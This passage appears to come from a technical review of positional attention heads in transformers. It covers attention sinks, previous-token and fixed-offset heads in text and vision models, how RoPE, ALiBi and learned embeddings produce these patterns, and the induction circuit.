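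Before calculating the shares, Oskin removed the attention sinks, which took about 60 per cent of all attention. Oskin's broad definition of a sink includes the BOS token, the first 64 positions of each passage, every newline, and any other token that takes more than 5 per cent of the attention in the passage. The first column of figures below gives Oskin's shares of the remaining attention. The second multiplies them by 0.402, the proportion that did not go to sinks, to estimate each pattern's share of all attention.

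| Target | Share of non-sink attention (%) | Share of all attention (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| Previous token | 8.1 | 3.3 |
| 2–8 tokens back | 18.1 | 7.3 |
| 9–16 tokens back | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| 17–64 tokens back | 12.7 | 5.1 |
| Content words 65 or more back | 18.4 | 7.4 |
| Function words 65 or more back | 17.3 | 7.0 |
| Repetition and text structure | 11.7 | 4.7 |
| Sinks | – | 59.8 |

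The first five rows add up to 52.5 per cent, so just over half of the non-sink attention stays within 64 tokens. That is only about 21 per cent of all attention. Not all of it is positional, because a head can attend to a word 30 tokens back for its meaning.

Most heads divide their attention among several targets. The median head's largest category holds 23 per cent of its non-sink attention. When Oskin graded the heads by how much they concentrate on one category, one counted as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and the other 1,005 as diffuse. But when Oskin merged the categories into four families, 191 heads counted as nearly pure local heads. This is because a head that spreads its attention over the last ten tokens is still attending locally, even though it doesn't concentrate on any single offset.

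The census excludes sinks, so it is unsuitable for counting position-zero heads. If a head gives 95 per cent of its attention to BOS, its category depends only on the other 5 per cent. Oskin does report that the median head puts at least 90 per cent of its attention on sinks for 3.8 per cent of queries, and that a quarter of the heads do so for more than 22.6 per cent. Sinks take most of the attention overall, but the typical head rarely gives them nearly all of it.

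Oskin did not ablate any heads to check these categories. The census shows where attention goes in English novels, but a category with a large share may still matter little to the model's predictions.

### Fixed shifts in images

In images, a fixed offset has a direction as well as a distance. The common vision transformer ViT-B/16 divides a 224-by-224-pixel picture into a 14-by-14 grid of patches and lists them row by row. The patch directly above the current one is 16 pixels away but 14 tokens earlier in the list. A head that always attends to that patch is a fixed-offset head, even though its target is far from the previous token in the list.

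*On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers* (Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi, 2020) connected such shifts with convolution, the main operation of earlier image networks. A convolution with a 3-by-3 filter applies a separate set of weights to a pixel and each of its eight neighbours, then adds the results. Nine heads can do the same if each attends to a different one of the nine shifts and has its own value and output weights. Cordonnier and colleagues proved that an attention layer with enough heads and a suitable position encoding can express any convolutional layer. The proof does not establish what ordinary vision transformers learn.

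Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Matters*, studied attention heads in ViT-B/16 models trained by six different methods. For 5,000 images, they shifted each patch's attention map so that the patch was at the centre, then averaged the maps for each head. In these averages, a head that attends at a fixed offset from each patch appears as a spot away from the centre. They found such heads in all six models, whether training used labels, captions, comparisons between images or the reconstruction of hidden patches. Other heads attended almost only to their own patch, to a soft neighbourhood around it, or to a stretch along one or both axes.

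Walmer and colleagues argue that the offset heads are necessary. A head with a symmetrical neighbourhood can detect that one feature is near another but not whether it is to the left or the right, and a transformer has no built-in operation for checking this. All six models have offset heads, which is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it. Proof would require removing the heads or preventing a model from forming them.

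Vision transformers have related patterns. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) describes a first-layer head, L0H4, in which every patch attends strongly to itself. *AttentionViz* (2023) shows heads in layers 3 and 4 of ViT-32 where a patch attends to all the patches in its row or column. Text has no exact equivalent of a column, although the line-break head in Claude Haiku 3.5 comes close.

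### Where the patterns sit in the model

Previous-token heads are more common in early layers, but they also occur in later ones. In Cheng and colleagues' list for Gemma, 21 of the 39 heads that average at least 0.1 at offset one are in the first six of 28 layers. In Qwen2.5, half of the 86 such heads are in the first seven of 28 layers. The heads in Llama3 are spread more evenly, and all three models have some in the final layer. Xu also finds most of the strong previous-token heads in the first four layers of three models with about a billion active parameters, but the strongest in OLMo 1B is L11H10.

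Current-token heads tend to appear in later layers. In the final layer, 12 of Gemma's 16 heads and 18 of Llama3's 32 give the current token at least 0.1 of their attention on average. Qwen2.5 has no such head before layer 14. Xu found no first-token heads in layers 0 or 1 of any model tested, at any stage of training. In Oskin's census, the share of attention on sinks rises from 35–39 per cent in layer 0 to 84 per cent in layer 2. This is consistent with Xu's result because the sinks in layer 0 include newlines and the first 64 positions.

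The balance between local and distant attention changes little with depth in Mistral-7B. Targets within 64 tokens get between 48 and 57 per cent of the non-sink attention in every group of layers. The balance varies more in vision transformers. Walmer and colleagues found many heads with long-range attention in the first layers of all six models, and shorter attention distances around layers 3 to 6. In later layers, the distances grew again in models trained with labels, captions or image comparisons, but stayed shorter in those trained to reconstruct images.

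### Which counts are comparable

Four studies give counts of previous-token heads, but each uses a different test.

| Study and model | Test | Heads that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, BERT-base | More than 50% of attention on average | 4 of 144 (2.8%) |
| Cheng and colleagues, Gemma-7B | At least 10% on average | 39 of 448 (8.7%) |
| Cheng and colleagues, Llama3-8B | At least 10% on average | 50 of 1,024 (4.9%) |
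| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | At least 10% on average | 86 of 784 (11.0%) |
| Xu, Pythia 1B | Highest ratio is for the previous token, and at least 100 | 8 of 128 (6.3%) |
| Xu, OLMo 1B | Highest ratio is for the previous token, and at least 100 | 9 of 256 (3.5%) |
| Oskin, Mistral-7B | Largest category of non-sink attention | 214 of 1,024 (20.9%) |

The three rows from Cheng and colleagues can be compared with each other because they use the same texts, lengths and threshold. Xu's two rows can also be compared with each other. BERT's 2.8 per cent is not comparable with Mistral's 20.9 per cent, because Oskin's count can include a head that puts less than a quarter of its non-sink attention, and a far smaller share of its total attention, on the previous token.

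We can compare these models with BERT more fairly by applying Clark and colleagues' threshold of one half to the averages that Cheng and colleagues report for the top heads. By that measure, Gemma has one previous-token head, Llama3 has two, Qwen2.5 has at least three and BERT has four. Sharp previous-token heads are therefore rare in all four models. The large models have no more of them in proportion to their size, except possibly Qwen2.5, for which only the top three averages are available. The texts still differ in length, which affects the comparison because a head in a text of 6,000 tokens has many more places to send its attention than one in a passage of 128.

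The number of previous-token heads found also depends on the kind of text. On random tokens, the average attention at offset one rises from 0.364 to 0.741 for Gemma's L19H13 and from 0.333 to 0.752 for L13H3. At the same threshold, Gemma would have at least three previous-token heads instead of one. This may be because ordinary text contains other tokens that match these heads' queries and draw attention away. Xu's counts come from mostly random tokens, so they may be higher than they would be on prose.

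Xu also reports that each of three smaller models has exactly one extreme previous-token head: L6H9 in the GPT-2-type model, L3H2 in Pythia 160M and L5H2 in Pythia 410M. Their ratios are all above 23,000, which corresponds to roughly 99 per cent of the head's attention. Pythia 1B has more than one such head, since L3H5 and L6H3 both have ratios above a million.

Counting heads may not be the best way to measure how common a pattern is. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a language model's weights into smaller components and examines what each one does. In that model, L1H1 is the clearest previous-token head, but many other heads, including several in the same layer, also give the previous token substantial attention. A count based on a high threshold would find L1H1 but miss these other heads. One component of the query weights and one of the key weights, both spread across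 several heads, produce much of this behaviour. Ablating the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens.

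## How the weights produce a fixed-offset pattern

In a fixed-offset head, the attention logits must be highest at one distance from the query, regardless of which tokens are there. How the query and key matrices achieve this depends on how the model encodes position. With absolute embeddings, the matrices have to extract position information from the residual stream, while ALiBi and RoPE supply it inside each head.

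### One vector per position

The pattern is easiest to build when the position embeddings $e_0, e_1, e_2, \ldots$ are orthogonal and have length one, so that $e_i \cdot e_j$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. For a head to attend $k$ steps back, its query matrix maps $e_i$ to $\beta e_{i-k}$, and its key matrix leaves $e_j$ unchanged. The logit is then $\beta$ at position $i-k$ and 0 everywhere else.

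The first $k$ queries have no token $k$ steps back, so all their logits would be 0 and they would spread their attention evenly. A bonus of $\beta/2$ for the BOS token at position zero gives them a default. For queries with $i > k$, the logits become

$$s_{i,j} = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } j = i-k, \\ \beta/2 & \text{if } j = 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $\beta = 20$ and 1,000 visible tokens, the token $k$ steps back receives more than 99.99 per cent of the attention. If a query has no token $k$ steps back, the attention score for BOS is 10 higher than for any other token.

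The default can also depend on the query token. Suppose that every query token except a digit adds another $\beta$ to the logit of BOS. For these queries, BOS has a logit of $3\beta/2$ and the token $k$ steps back has a logit of $\beta$, so the head attends to BOS. It still attends $k$ steps back when the query is a digit. On a text with few digits, this fixed-offset head would look like a position-zero head.

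*Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (Anand, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-layer transformer built by hand, with heads that select tokens by position. The transformer runs the weighted majority algorithm, which combines the predictions of several experts and gives more weight to those who have been right more often. Each expert's tokens are always at the same positions, so position alone identifies the expert. The construction is exact only when $\beta$ is infinite, but for a fixed number of experts and rounds, a large enough finite $\beta$ keeps the error below any chosen limit.

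Constructions like these prove that attention can express the pattern, but a trained model rarely has enough dimensions for them. GPT-2 small has 1,024 positions and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, and each head's queries and keys have only 64. A head can therefore represent at most 64 positions with mutually orthogonal vectors.

### Ramps and helices in GPT-2

For GPT-2's first layer, write $t$ for a token embedding, $p$ for a position embedding and $M$ for the combined query and key matrices. Leaving aside normalisation and biases, the logit has four terms:

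$$(t_i + p_i)^{\top} M\, (t_j + p_j) = t_i^{\top} M t_j + t_i^{\top} M p_j + p_i^{\top} M t_j + p_i^{\top} M p_j .$$

The last term depends only on positions. If it peaks at $j = i-1$ for every $i$ and outweighs the other terms, the head is a previous-token head.

GPT-2's learned position embeddings trace a helix, which makes such a peak possible. In some directions the value rises or falls steadily with position, and in others it oscillates with a period of about 512 tokens, half the model's maximum input length. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model*, a blog post about a much smaller model, shows a helix there too. In that model, the dot product between two position embeddings falls as the positions move apart and then begins to oscillate. One step along a helix is the same rotation and shift wherever it starts, so a single matrix can turn every $p_i$ into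 something close to $p_{i-1}$. The post gives this as a likely reason for the helix but doesn't test it. Position zero doesn't fit the pattern, because its dot products with nearby positions are small and negative, while those between other neighbours are large and positive.

This method separates adjacent positions poorly because neighbouring points on the helix are very close together. With a period of 512, one step turns the circular part by about 0.012 radians. If $M$ aligns each query with the embedding one step back, the circular part contributes $A\cos(0.012(\Delta - 1))$ to the logit, where $\Delta$ is the distance from the query and $A$ is the height of the peak. The peak at $\Delta = 1$ exceeds the values on either side by only about $0.000075A$, so a difference of 4 would require an $A$ of more than 50,000.

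The early previous-token heads in GPT-2 small use a slope instead of a peak. Their queries line up with the helix's direction of travel at the current position, so the logit rises with every later position. On the circular part, it rises by about $0.012A$ per step, some 160 times the lead that the peak would give. The causal mask removes every token after the current one, so the slope gives the current token the highest logit. These heads also give low logits to tokens whose vectors resemble the current token's own, which lowers the current token's logit and leaves the previous token with the highest.

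If the logit rises by $s$ per position and the current token gets no attention, the previous token's share of the attention in a long text is $1 - e^{-s}$. That share is two thirds for a slope of 1.1 and 95 per cent for a slope of 3. L2H2 and L3H3 put about twice as much attention on the previous token as on all other tokens together, which would correspond to a slope of roughly 1.1 if their logits rose evenly.

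In the first layer, most of the slope comes from the query bias, a constant vector that GPT-2 adds to every query. For L0H0, with the query at position 500, the bias term is more than 20 higher at position 500 than at position 150, a slope of about 0.06 per token. The position-with-position term offsets only about 3 of that difference, and mainly steepens the slope just before the query. Because the bias is the same for every query, it helps explain why the kernels that Gibson measured in this layer depend so little on the current token. Heads 3, 4 and 7, the layer's local-window heads, have the steepest slopes.

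GPT-2 gets position information from its position embeddings and, at a finer scale, from the causal mask, through early heads that attend broadly to the tokens before them. Averaging the embeddings in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions share one vector, leaves the model's output almost unchanged, and the main previous-token heads, L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11, still attend to the previous token. Performance starts to suffer with groups of about 50 to 100. Stopping every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 disturbs L4H11's attention pattern, even with the position embeddings intact.

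L4H11 is also far sharper than the other two, with about 100 times as much attention on the previous token as on everything else. Its logits have a distinct peak one step back instead of rising and then dipping, apparently because the head reads what the earlier, blurrier previous-token heads have written to the residual stream. Averaging the accumulated position information in groups of ten just before L2H2 ruins that head's pattern, while doing the same before L4H11 has little effect. L4H11 does work less well when the same token occurs twice in a row, as one would expect if the earlier heads exclude the current token by its resemblance to the query, since they would then exclude the duplicate too. Most of these observations come from a few prompts, so they are better evidence of how the mechanism works than of how reliable it is.

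### ALiBi's fixed slopes

A logit that rises linearly with key position is equivalent to a penalty on distance. For a query at position $i$, the logit $sj$ of the key at position $j$ equals $si - s(i-j)$. The $si$ term is the same for every key, so the softmax cancels it, leaving ALiBi's penalty with slope $s$. GPT-2 learns its slopes in training, whereas Press and colleagues fixed ALiBi's in advance, halving them from one head to the next.

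When the content of the tokens makes no difference, an ALiBi head with slope $m$ gives a token at distance $\Delta$ a weight proportional to $e^{-m\Delta}$. In a long text, four of the eight slopes produce these patterns:

| Slope | Weight on current token | Weight on previous token | Distance over which the weight halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 1.4 tokens |
| 1/4 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2.8 tokens |
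| 1/16 | 0.061 | 0.057 | 11 tokens |
| 1/256 | 0.0039 | 0.0039 | 177 tokens |

The heads begin training with local windows of very different widths. No slope can put the peak at the previous token, because the penalty is always smallest at distance zero. Even if the steepest head excluded the current token, the penalty alone would give the previous token only 39 per cent of the attention. A sharp previous-token head in an ALiBi model has to get the rest from its queries and keys, for instance from position information that earlier layers put into the residual stream.

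### How one RoPE plane picks a distance

With RoPE, a head can put the peak at any distance. Each pair of numbers rotates in its own plane, so take a single plane that turns by $\theta$ radians per token. Before the rotation, the query points at angle $\alpha$ and the key at angle $\beta$. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. For a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$, with $\Delta = m - n$, the plane therefore contributes

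$$A\cos\big((\alpha + m\theta) - (\beta + n\theta)\big) = A\cos(\theta\Delta + \alpha - \beta).$$

Here $A$ is the product of the two lengths divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$. If the weights place the query behind the key by an angle of $k\theta$, then $\alpha - \beta = -k\theta$, and the contribution becomes

$$A\cos\big(\theta(\Delta - k)\big).$$

This is largest at $\Delta = k$, so $k$ is the preferred offset. The head is positional in this plane if $A$ and $k$ are the same for all tokens, which means all the keys share an arrow there, and all the queries share an arrow.

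In *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) construct a previous-token head by making all keys identical and each query a copy of that key rotated back by one step. After RoPE rotates the queries and keys, each query lines up exactly with the key one position earlier.

A single plane isn't enough, because a cosine repeats. With $A = 10$, $k = 1$ and $\theta = 1$, the previous token gets a logit of 10, but the token at distance 7 gets $10\cos 6$, or about 9.6, because six more steps turn the arrow by 6 radians, nearly a full circle of 6.28. After the softmax, the token at distance 7 has about two thirds of the previous token's weight. The table shows the total logit at several distances as more planes are added, each with the same $A$ and $k$.

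| Planes | Distance 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta = 1$ | 5.4 | 10 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| $\theta = 1$ and $0.5$ | 14.2 | 20 | 14.2 | −0.3 | 18.8 | 19.8 |
| $\theta = 1$, $0.5$ and $0.1$ | 24.1 | 30 | 24.1 | 8.0 | 21.5 | 29.8 |

The plane with $\theta = 0.5$ turns by 3 radians over the same six steps, nearly half a circle, so it contributes about −9.9 at distance 7. That brings the total to −0.3, compared with 20 for the previous token. But distance 14 still scores 18.8, because both planes come close to a whole number of turns there. Adding the third plane raises the maximum to 30, and distance 14 then scores 21.5. Distance 64 still nearly ties with the previous token, because all three planes complete whole turns every 62.8 tokens. A fourth plane with $\theta = 0.01$ would put distance 64 about 2 below the previous token.

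Slow planes can't produce a sharp head by themselves either. A plane adds $A(1 - \cos\theta)$ more to the score of the preferred token than to the scores of its neighbours. With $A = 10$, this difference is 4.6 for $\theta = 1$ but only 0.05 for $\theta = 0.1$. A sharp head therefore needs fast planes to separate neighbours, and planes with other frequencies to rule out the distances where the fast planes' contributions peak again.

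A head in Gemma-7B has 128 planes, with frequencies from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000. Ten of the planes have frequencies between 0.5 and 1. If those ten had the same $A$ and a preferred offset of 1, their total would be $10A$ at distance 1, about $7.3A$ at distances 0 and 2, and about $-2A$ at distance 7.

### Which frequencies trained heads use

Each plane contributes at most $A$, so the lengths of a head's queries and keys in that plane limit how much the head can use its frequency. Barbero and colleagues averaged these lengths in Gemma-7B over ten Shakespeare quotations. In every layer, the low frequencies had by far the longest vectors. The vectors at high frequencies mostly had lengths close to zero, with some use of these frequencies in the first and last layers.

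In the first layer, heads 5 and 8 stood out for their use of high frequencies, and both were positional. If Barbero and colleagues number heads from one, these are L0H4 and L0H7, the sharpest current-token and previous-token heads that Cheng and colleagues found in the same model. A current-token head in the last layer also relied mostly on high frequencies. Barbero and colleagues report consistent results for Llama 3.1 8B.

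Barbero and colleagues also dispute the common explanation, first given by RoPE's inventors, that RoPE works because it makes attention fade with distance. They found that the logits fade when every entry of the query and key is 1, but that the expected logit is zero at every distance when the entries are drawn at random from a normal distribution. They also prove that for any query and any distance, some key makes the logit largest at that distance. RoPE therefore has no built-in preference for nearby tokens comparable to ALiBi's penalty, and whether a head attends to nearby tokens depends on the angles and lengths it learns.

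The low frequencies suit content-based attention. A plane that turns by 1/10,000 of a radian per token hardly changes over a few hundred tokens, so a matching query and key still match at that distance. But after 10,000 tokens the plane has turned by one radian, and a perfect match keeps only 54 per cent of its logit. Barbero and colleagues propose leaving the slowest planes unrotated, and report that this improved models with 2 billion parameters.

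They prove that a head without any position encoding cannot produce the current-token or previous-token pattern. In the first layer, for example, both copies of "had" in the phrase "had had" have the same key, so any later query must give them the same weight regardless of distance. In later layers, the keys can differ because earlier layers have added position information, as they do for GPT-2's L4H11. The proof therefore limits what a head can do by itself, without position information from earlier layers.

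Urrutia and colleagues extended the frequency analysis to every head of the models they had scored. They treated each plane of each head as a small head and computed its positional and symbolic scores with their block-swapping test. Low-frequency planes behaved symbolically, and those with moderately high frequencies behaved positionally. At the highest frequencies, some heads scored high on both, which by their theorem implies nearly even attention.

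That last result seems to conflict with the heads in Gemma-7B that use the highest frequencies for sharp positional patterns. The scoring method may partly explain this, because it averages attention over blocks, each a sentence of about six tokens. The fastest plane completes a turn in roughly the same number of tokens, so its peaks and troughs largely cancel within each block. A plane that sharply distinguishes neighbouring tokens could therefore look uniform.

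The results for head 12:0 of Gemma-2 show how the planes combine. Most of the length of the head's keys is in the lowest frequencies, which accounts for its high symbolic score. A smaller part is spread over a wide range of intermediate frequencies, and the head's positional score is also fairly high.

### Restricting a head to one frequency

A link between frequency and behaviour in a trained model could have other causes, so Urrutia and colleagues also controlled the frequency directly. They trained small models with one layer, one head and one RoPE plane at ten different frequencies, using 32 context tokens and one query token.

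In the index task, the query is a number and the model must return the symbol at that position. In the retrieval task, the query is a symbol and the model must return the number attached to it. The model failed the index task when the frequency $\theta$ was too low and the retrieval task when $\theta$ was too high. Only the frequency differed between the runs, so this is good evidence that the available frequency determines what a single-plane head can learn.

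It is less informative about large models, and the frequencies in the test were all fairly low. The highest, 0.19 radians per token, takes all 33 tokens to make one full turn, about five times slower than the fastest plane in an ordinary model. Urrutia and colleagues show why their theoretical solution to the index task needs this limit. Its logits are $\cos(\theta(j-i))$, where $j$ is the requested position and $i$ is the key's position. Once $\theta$ exceeds $2\pi/n$ for a sequence of $n$ tokens, more than one position can reach the maximum. The near-tie at distance 7 in the earlier example is the same problem, and keeping the rotation below a full turn avoids it. The low frequency also makes the peak blunt, which is less of a problem in a sequence of 33 tokens than in one of 3,300.

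When the frequency was too low for the index task, the models lost the most accuracy on answers in the middle of the sequence. This happens because, with a small $\theta$, the cosine gives nearly the same logit to the requested position and those closest to it. A position in the middle has neighbors with similar logits on both sides, while one at either end has them on only one side. The resulting U-shaped accuracy resembles the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models retrieve facts less reliably from the middle of a long prompt, but the experiment doesn't establish that the two have the same cause. In the retrieval task, frequencies that were too high produced the opposite shape, with the best accuracy in the middle.

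Multiple planes can also combine the two behaviours. One plane was not enough to find a label's last occurrence, but two were, as long as the first had $\theta = 0$ and the second turned slowly. The first plane matches the label by content, and the second adds a preference for recent tokens that is too small to favour a wrong label but large enough to favour the later of two matches.

### When positional heads fail on longer inputs

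In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) studied how such heads form during training and what happens when the input gets longer. They trained two models from scratch on sequences of 17 tokens. Each model had 12 layers with one head per layer.

In the number task, each number is how many tokens to jump back. The model starts at the last token and must return the letter it reaches by following the jumps. In "a b c d 3 5 1", the final 1 leads to the 5, and the 5 leads to "a". In the letter task, each token is a pair, and its second letter matches the first letter of an earlier pair. In "a4 b2 c7 fa gb hf", "hf" leads to "fa", which leads to "a4". The training data for both tasks contained chains of one to four jumps.

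Although both tasks have the same structure, the number task needed positional and symbolic heads, while the letter task needed only symbolic ones. At the start of training, every head attended almost evenly and scored high on both measures. Accuracy reached its maximum only after the heads had become clearly one type or the other. In the number task, the model learned chains of one jump first and longer chains later, as more positional heads formed. In the letter task, it learned all chain lengths at almost the same time, when a symbolic head formed in the last layer. The researchers compared the timing of these events but did not ablate the heads, so the connection with accuracy is a correlation.

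The positional heads in the number task are a variation on the fixed-offset head. For a query containing the number $\sigma$, the theoretical solution has the logit

$$\cos\big(\theta(\Delta - \sigma)\big),$$

so the query token sets the preferred offset. A fixed-offset head is the special case in which every query token sets the same one. In the trained model, the most important plane of the layer they examined looked much like this solution: the keys pointed in nearly the same direction, and the queries fanned out by number. The frequencies fit as well. In the first four layers of the number model, the average frequency, weighted by use, was between 0.87 and 1 radian per token. In the last seven layers, which mainly pass the answer along, it was about 0.005. In the letter model, it never rose above 0.09.

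To test longer inputs, Urrutia and colleagues inserted extra symbols before the part of the sequence containing the answer. The path to the answer stayed the same, so a model could ignore the extra symbols. The letter model kept more than 90 per cent accuracy at lengths up to 850 tokens, about 50 times the training length. The number model performed poorly with any added length.

Part of the difficulty is common to both models. If the logits have an upper limit, more tokens mean less attention for the right one. To isolate the rest, the researchers define the discrepancy, the largest gap between the highest and second-highest logit on any input of $n$ tokens. For the positional solution with one plane, they prove that

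$$\text{discrepancy} \le \min\left\{\,1 - \cos\theta,\; \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\right\}.$$

The first limit is the lead over the neighbouring tokens, and the second is the lead over tokens at which the rotation nearly repeats. If a circle is divided into $n$ equal arcs, at least two of the $n+1$ angles $0, \theta, 2\theta, \dots, n\theta$ fall in the same arc. Those two angles are some number of steps $k \le n$ apart, so $k$ steps bring the plane within $2\pi/n$ of a whole number of turns. A token $k$ steps from the target therefore has almost the same logit. The target's lead over that token is at most about $0.07A$ for $n = 17$ and $0.002A$ for $n = 100$, so a lead of 4 at 100 tokens would require $A$ to be about 2,000.

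The symbolic solution has a discrepancy of at most $1 - \cos(\omega - n\theta)$, where $\omega$ is $2\pi$ divided by the size of the alphabet. With eight letters and $\theta = 0$, this bound is about 0.29 at any text length. With a small positive $\theta$, the bound shrinks slowly as the text grows.

These limits apply to heads with one plane, and a head with many planes can escape the positional limit. With ten planes, the same counting argument rules out nothing at 1,000 tokens. Gemma's L0H7, for example, stays sharp in texts of thousands of tokens. The number model more likely failed because its training included no distance greater than 16. That training would not have penalised a near-tie at distance 40, whereas a model trained on long texts has to avoid one. If so, positional heads fail mainly beyond the distances they were trained on.

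The researchers then gave one-jump versions of both tasks to three large commercial models, with reasoning turned off. Length here is the number of tokens before the query, and the figures are average accuracies over five runs.

| Model and task | 12 tokens | 32 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, number | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| GPT 5.4, letter | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| GPT 5.5, number | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
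| GPT 5.5, letter | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, number | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, letter | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

All three models clearly find the number task harder, and their accuracy on it falls faster as the list grows, as the theory predicts. But the comparison favours the letter task, because the researchers kept only models that scored at least 85 per cent on that task at length 16 and set no such condition for the number task. This rule excluded Qwen 3.6 Plus, GPT 4.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. Two of the remaining models already did badly on the number task with 12 tokens, so length can't be the whole problem. The answer can also be further back in a longer list, which makes counting harder, whereas the controlled experiment kept that distance the same. The weights of all three models are private, so outside researchers cannot check whether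 positional heads cause the errors.

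## What heads that read nearby tokens contribute

A previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. This is useful mostly because later heads and feed-forward blocks use the copied information. The best-studied example is the induction circuit, in which a previous-token head lets a later head find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

### The induction circuit step by step

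If a text contains "A B" and A appears again later, an induction head raises the probability of B. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) gives the example of "Nathan", which GPT-2's tokenizer splits into "N" and "athan". Many tokens could follow "N" alone, but if "Nathan" has already appeared, GPT-2 assigns "athan" a much higher probability.

In the input "Nathan met Mary N", with a BOS token in front, the previous-token head runs first and marks each token's residual stream with the identity of the token before it. The induction head, in a later layer, then compares the current token with these marks. For illustration, a match gets a logit of 8 and everything else gets 0.

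| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Logit for the query "N" at position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | BOS | BOS | 0 |
| 1 | N | BOS | 0 |
| 2 | athan | N | 8 |
| 3 | met | athan | 0 |
| 4 | Mary | met | 0 |
| 5 | N | Mary | 0 |

The induction head gives "athan" 99.8 per cent of its attention, and its value and output matrices then raise the probability of "athan" as the next token. Without the previous-token head's marks, the query "N" could match only the earlier "N", and copying from there would predict a second "N". The marks must be written in an earlier layer, so the circuit needs two layers, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not one-layer ones. They also note that models with position embeddings in the residual stream can build an induction head without the previous-token route.

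The induction head's logit depends on how sharp the previous-token head is. Write $t_k$ for the embedding of the token at position $k$, $a_{j,k}$ for the weight that the previous-token head gives position $k$ when the query is at $j$, and $W$ for the product of the matrices along the route. The part of the logit that comes through the previous-token head is

$$s_{i,j} = \sum_{k \le j} a_{j,k}\; t_i^{\top} W\, t_k .$$

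If $a_{j,j-1}$ is 1, the sum reduces to $t_i^{\top} W\, t_{j-1}$, which compares the current token with the one before position $j$. Suppose a perfect match gives a logit of 10, 1,000 tokens are visible, and only B matches. A previous-token head with a weight of 0.9 gives B a logit of 9 and 89 per cent of the attention. With a weight of 0.3, B gets 2 per cent. Two such heads together raise its share to 29 per cent, so several heads that spread their attention can partly replace one of the rare heads that concentrate it on the previous token. Matrices with larger entries would also raise B's share, but they would amplify the information that a less focused head copies to the wrong tokens too.

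### How much the circuit explains

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argue that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, which they define as the fall in a model's loss as it reads more of a text. They measure it as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. Disabling induction heads in small models greatly reduced this improvement. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

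Those ablations removed the induction heads but left the heads that feed them. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) examined both layers of a small model. Each input contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then one of the images again, and the model had to return that image's label. The pairings of images and labels changed at random between inputs, so the model couldn't memorise them.

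The first layer had three previous-token heads. Each was enough on its own to give at least one of the strongest induction heads above-chance accuracy, and the connections between the two groups were many-to-many. Removing a single previous-token head can therefore have little effect even when the model depends on the information it carries.

Singh and colleagues found the same redundancy among the induction heads. The strongest head could reach about 98 per cent accuracy with the other seven heads in its layer turned off. Removing only that head also left accuracy at about 98 per cent because the other seven made up for it, so a removal test alone would make the strongest head look almost useless.

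Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested how completely the simple circuit describes a two-layer language model. Their method runs the model on one text but feeds a different text into every route that a hypothesis treats as unimportant. If the hypothesis is right, the loss on each token stays the same and the score is 100 per cent. A score of 0 means the hypothesis is as inaccurate as one that ignores both induction heads.

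| Routes that still receive the original text | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The simple circuit | 28.2% |
| Also the current token, B and the token before B, through any first-layer head | 48.6% |
| Also two more tokens before B and two before the current token | 55.2% |
| Also B itself as a key, whatever came before it | 73.5% |

Much of the first improvement comes from first-layer heads that attend to the current token. The induction heads read these heads' outputs as well as the token's own embedding. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes another small model whose induction circuit includes a current-token head, two previous-token heads and two induction heads.

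The third row reflects a first-layer head that attends to several recent tokens, which lets the model match a phrase instead of a single token. The last row reflects one of the induction heads, which also copies earlier tokens of kinds that tend to recur, regardless of what preceded them. These heads therefore do implement the simple circuit, but it is only a small part of what they do.

### Which part forms first

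In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) prove that in a simplified two-layer model, the induction head forms before the previous-token head, even though it reads that head's output. The input is a list of $N$ items, each followed by its label, with one of the items repeated at the end. Three numbers describe the circuit: how strongly each label attends to the item before it, how strongly the final item matches the retrieved items, and how strongly the model outputs the label it finds.

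The output strength grows first. Before training, both layers spread their attention evenly, so the second layer returns an average of everything in the list. That average contains the correct label, and passing it to the output already lowers the loss.

Matching comes next, because even an untrained first layer leaves a faint trace of each item at its label. If the fifth item is the ninth token, its label is the tenth token, which averages over ten tokens and so contains a tenth of the item, while the twentieth token contains only a twentieth. The trace is therefore stronger at the item's own label, where the second layer uses it, than at any later token, so the matching weights can start to grow. Once they have grown, sharper attention to the preceding item lowers the loss quickly, and the previous-token pattern forms last.

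The time to reach the first stage grows in proportion to $N$, and the time to reach the other two grows in proportion to $N^2$. For long lists, doubling the number of pairs makes the complete circuit take about four times as long to form.

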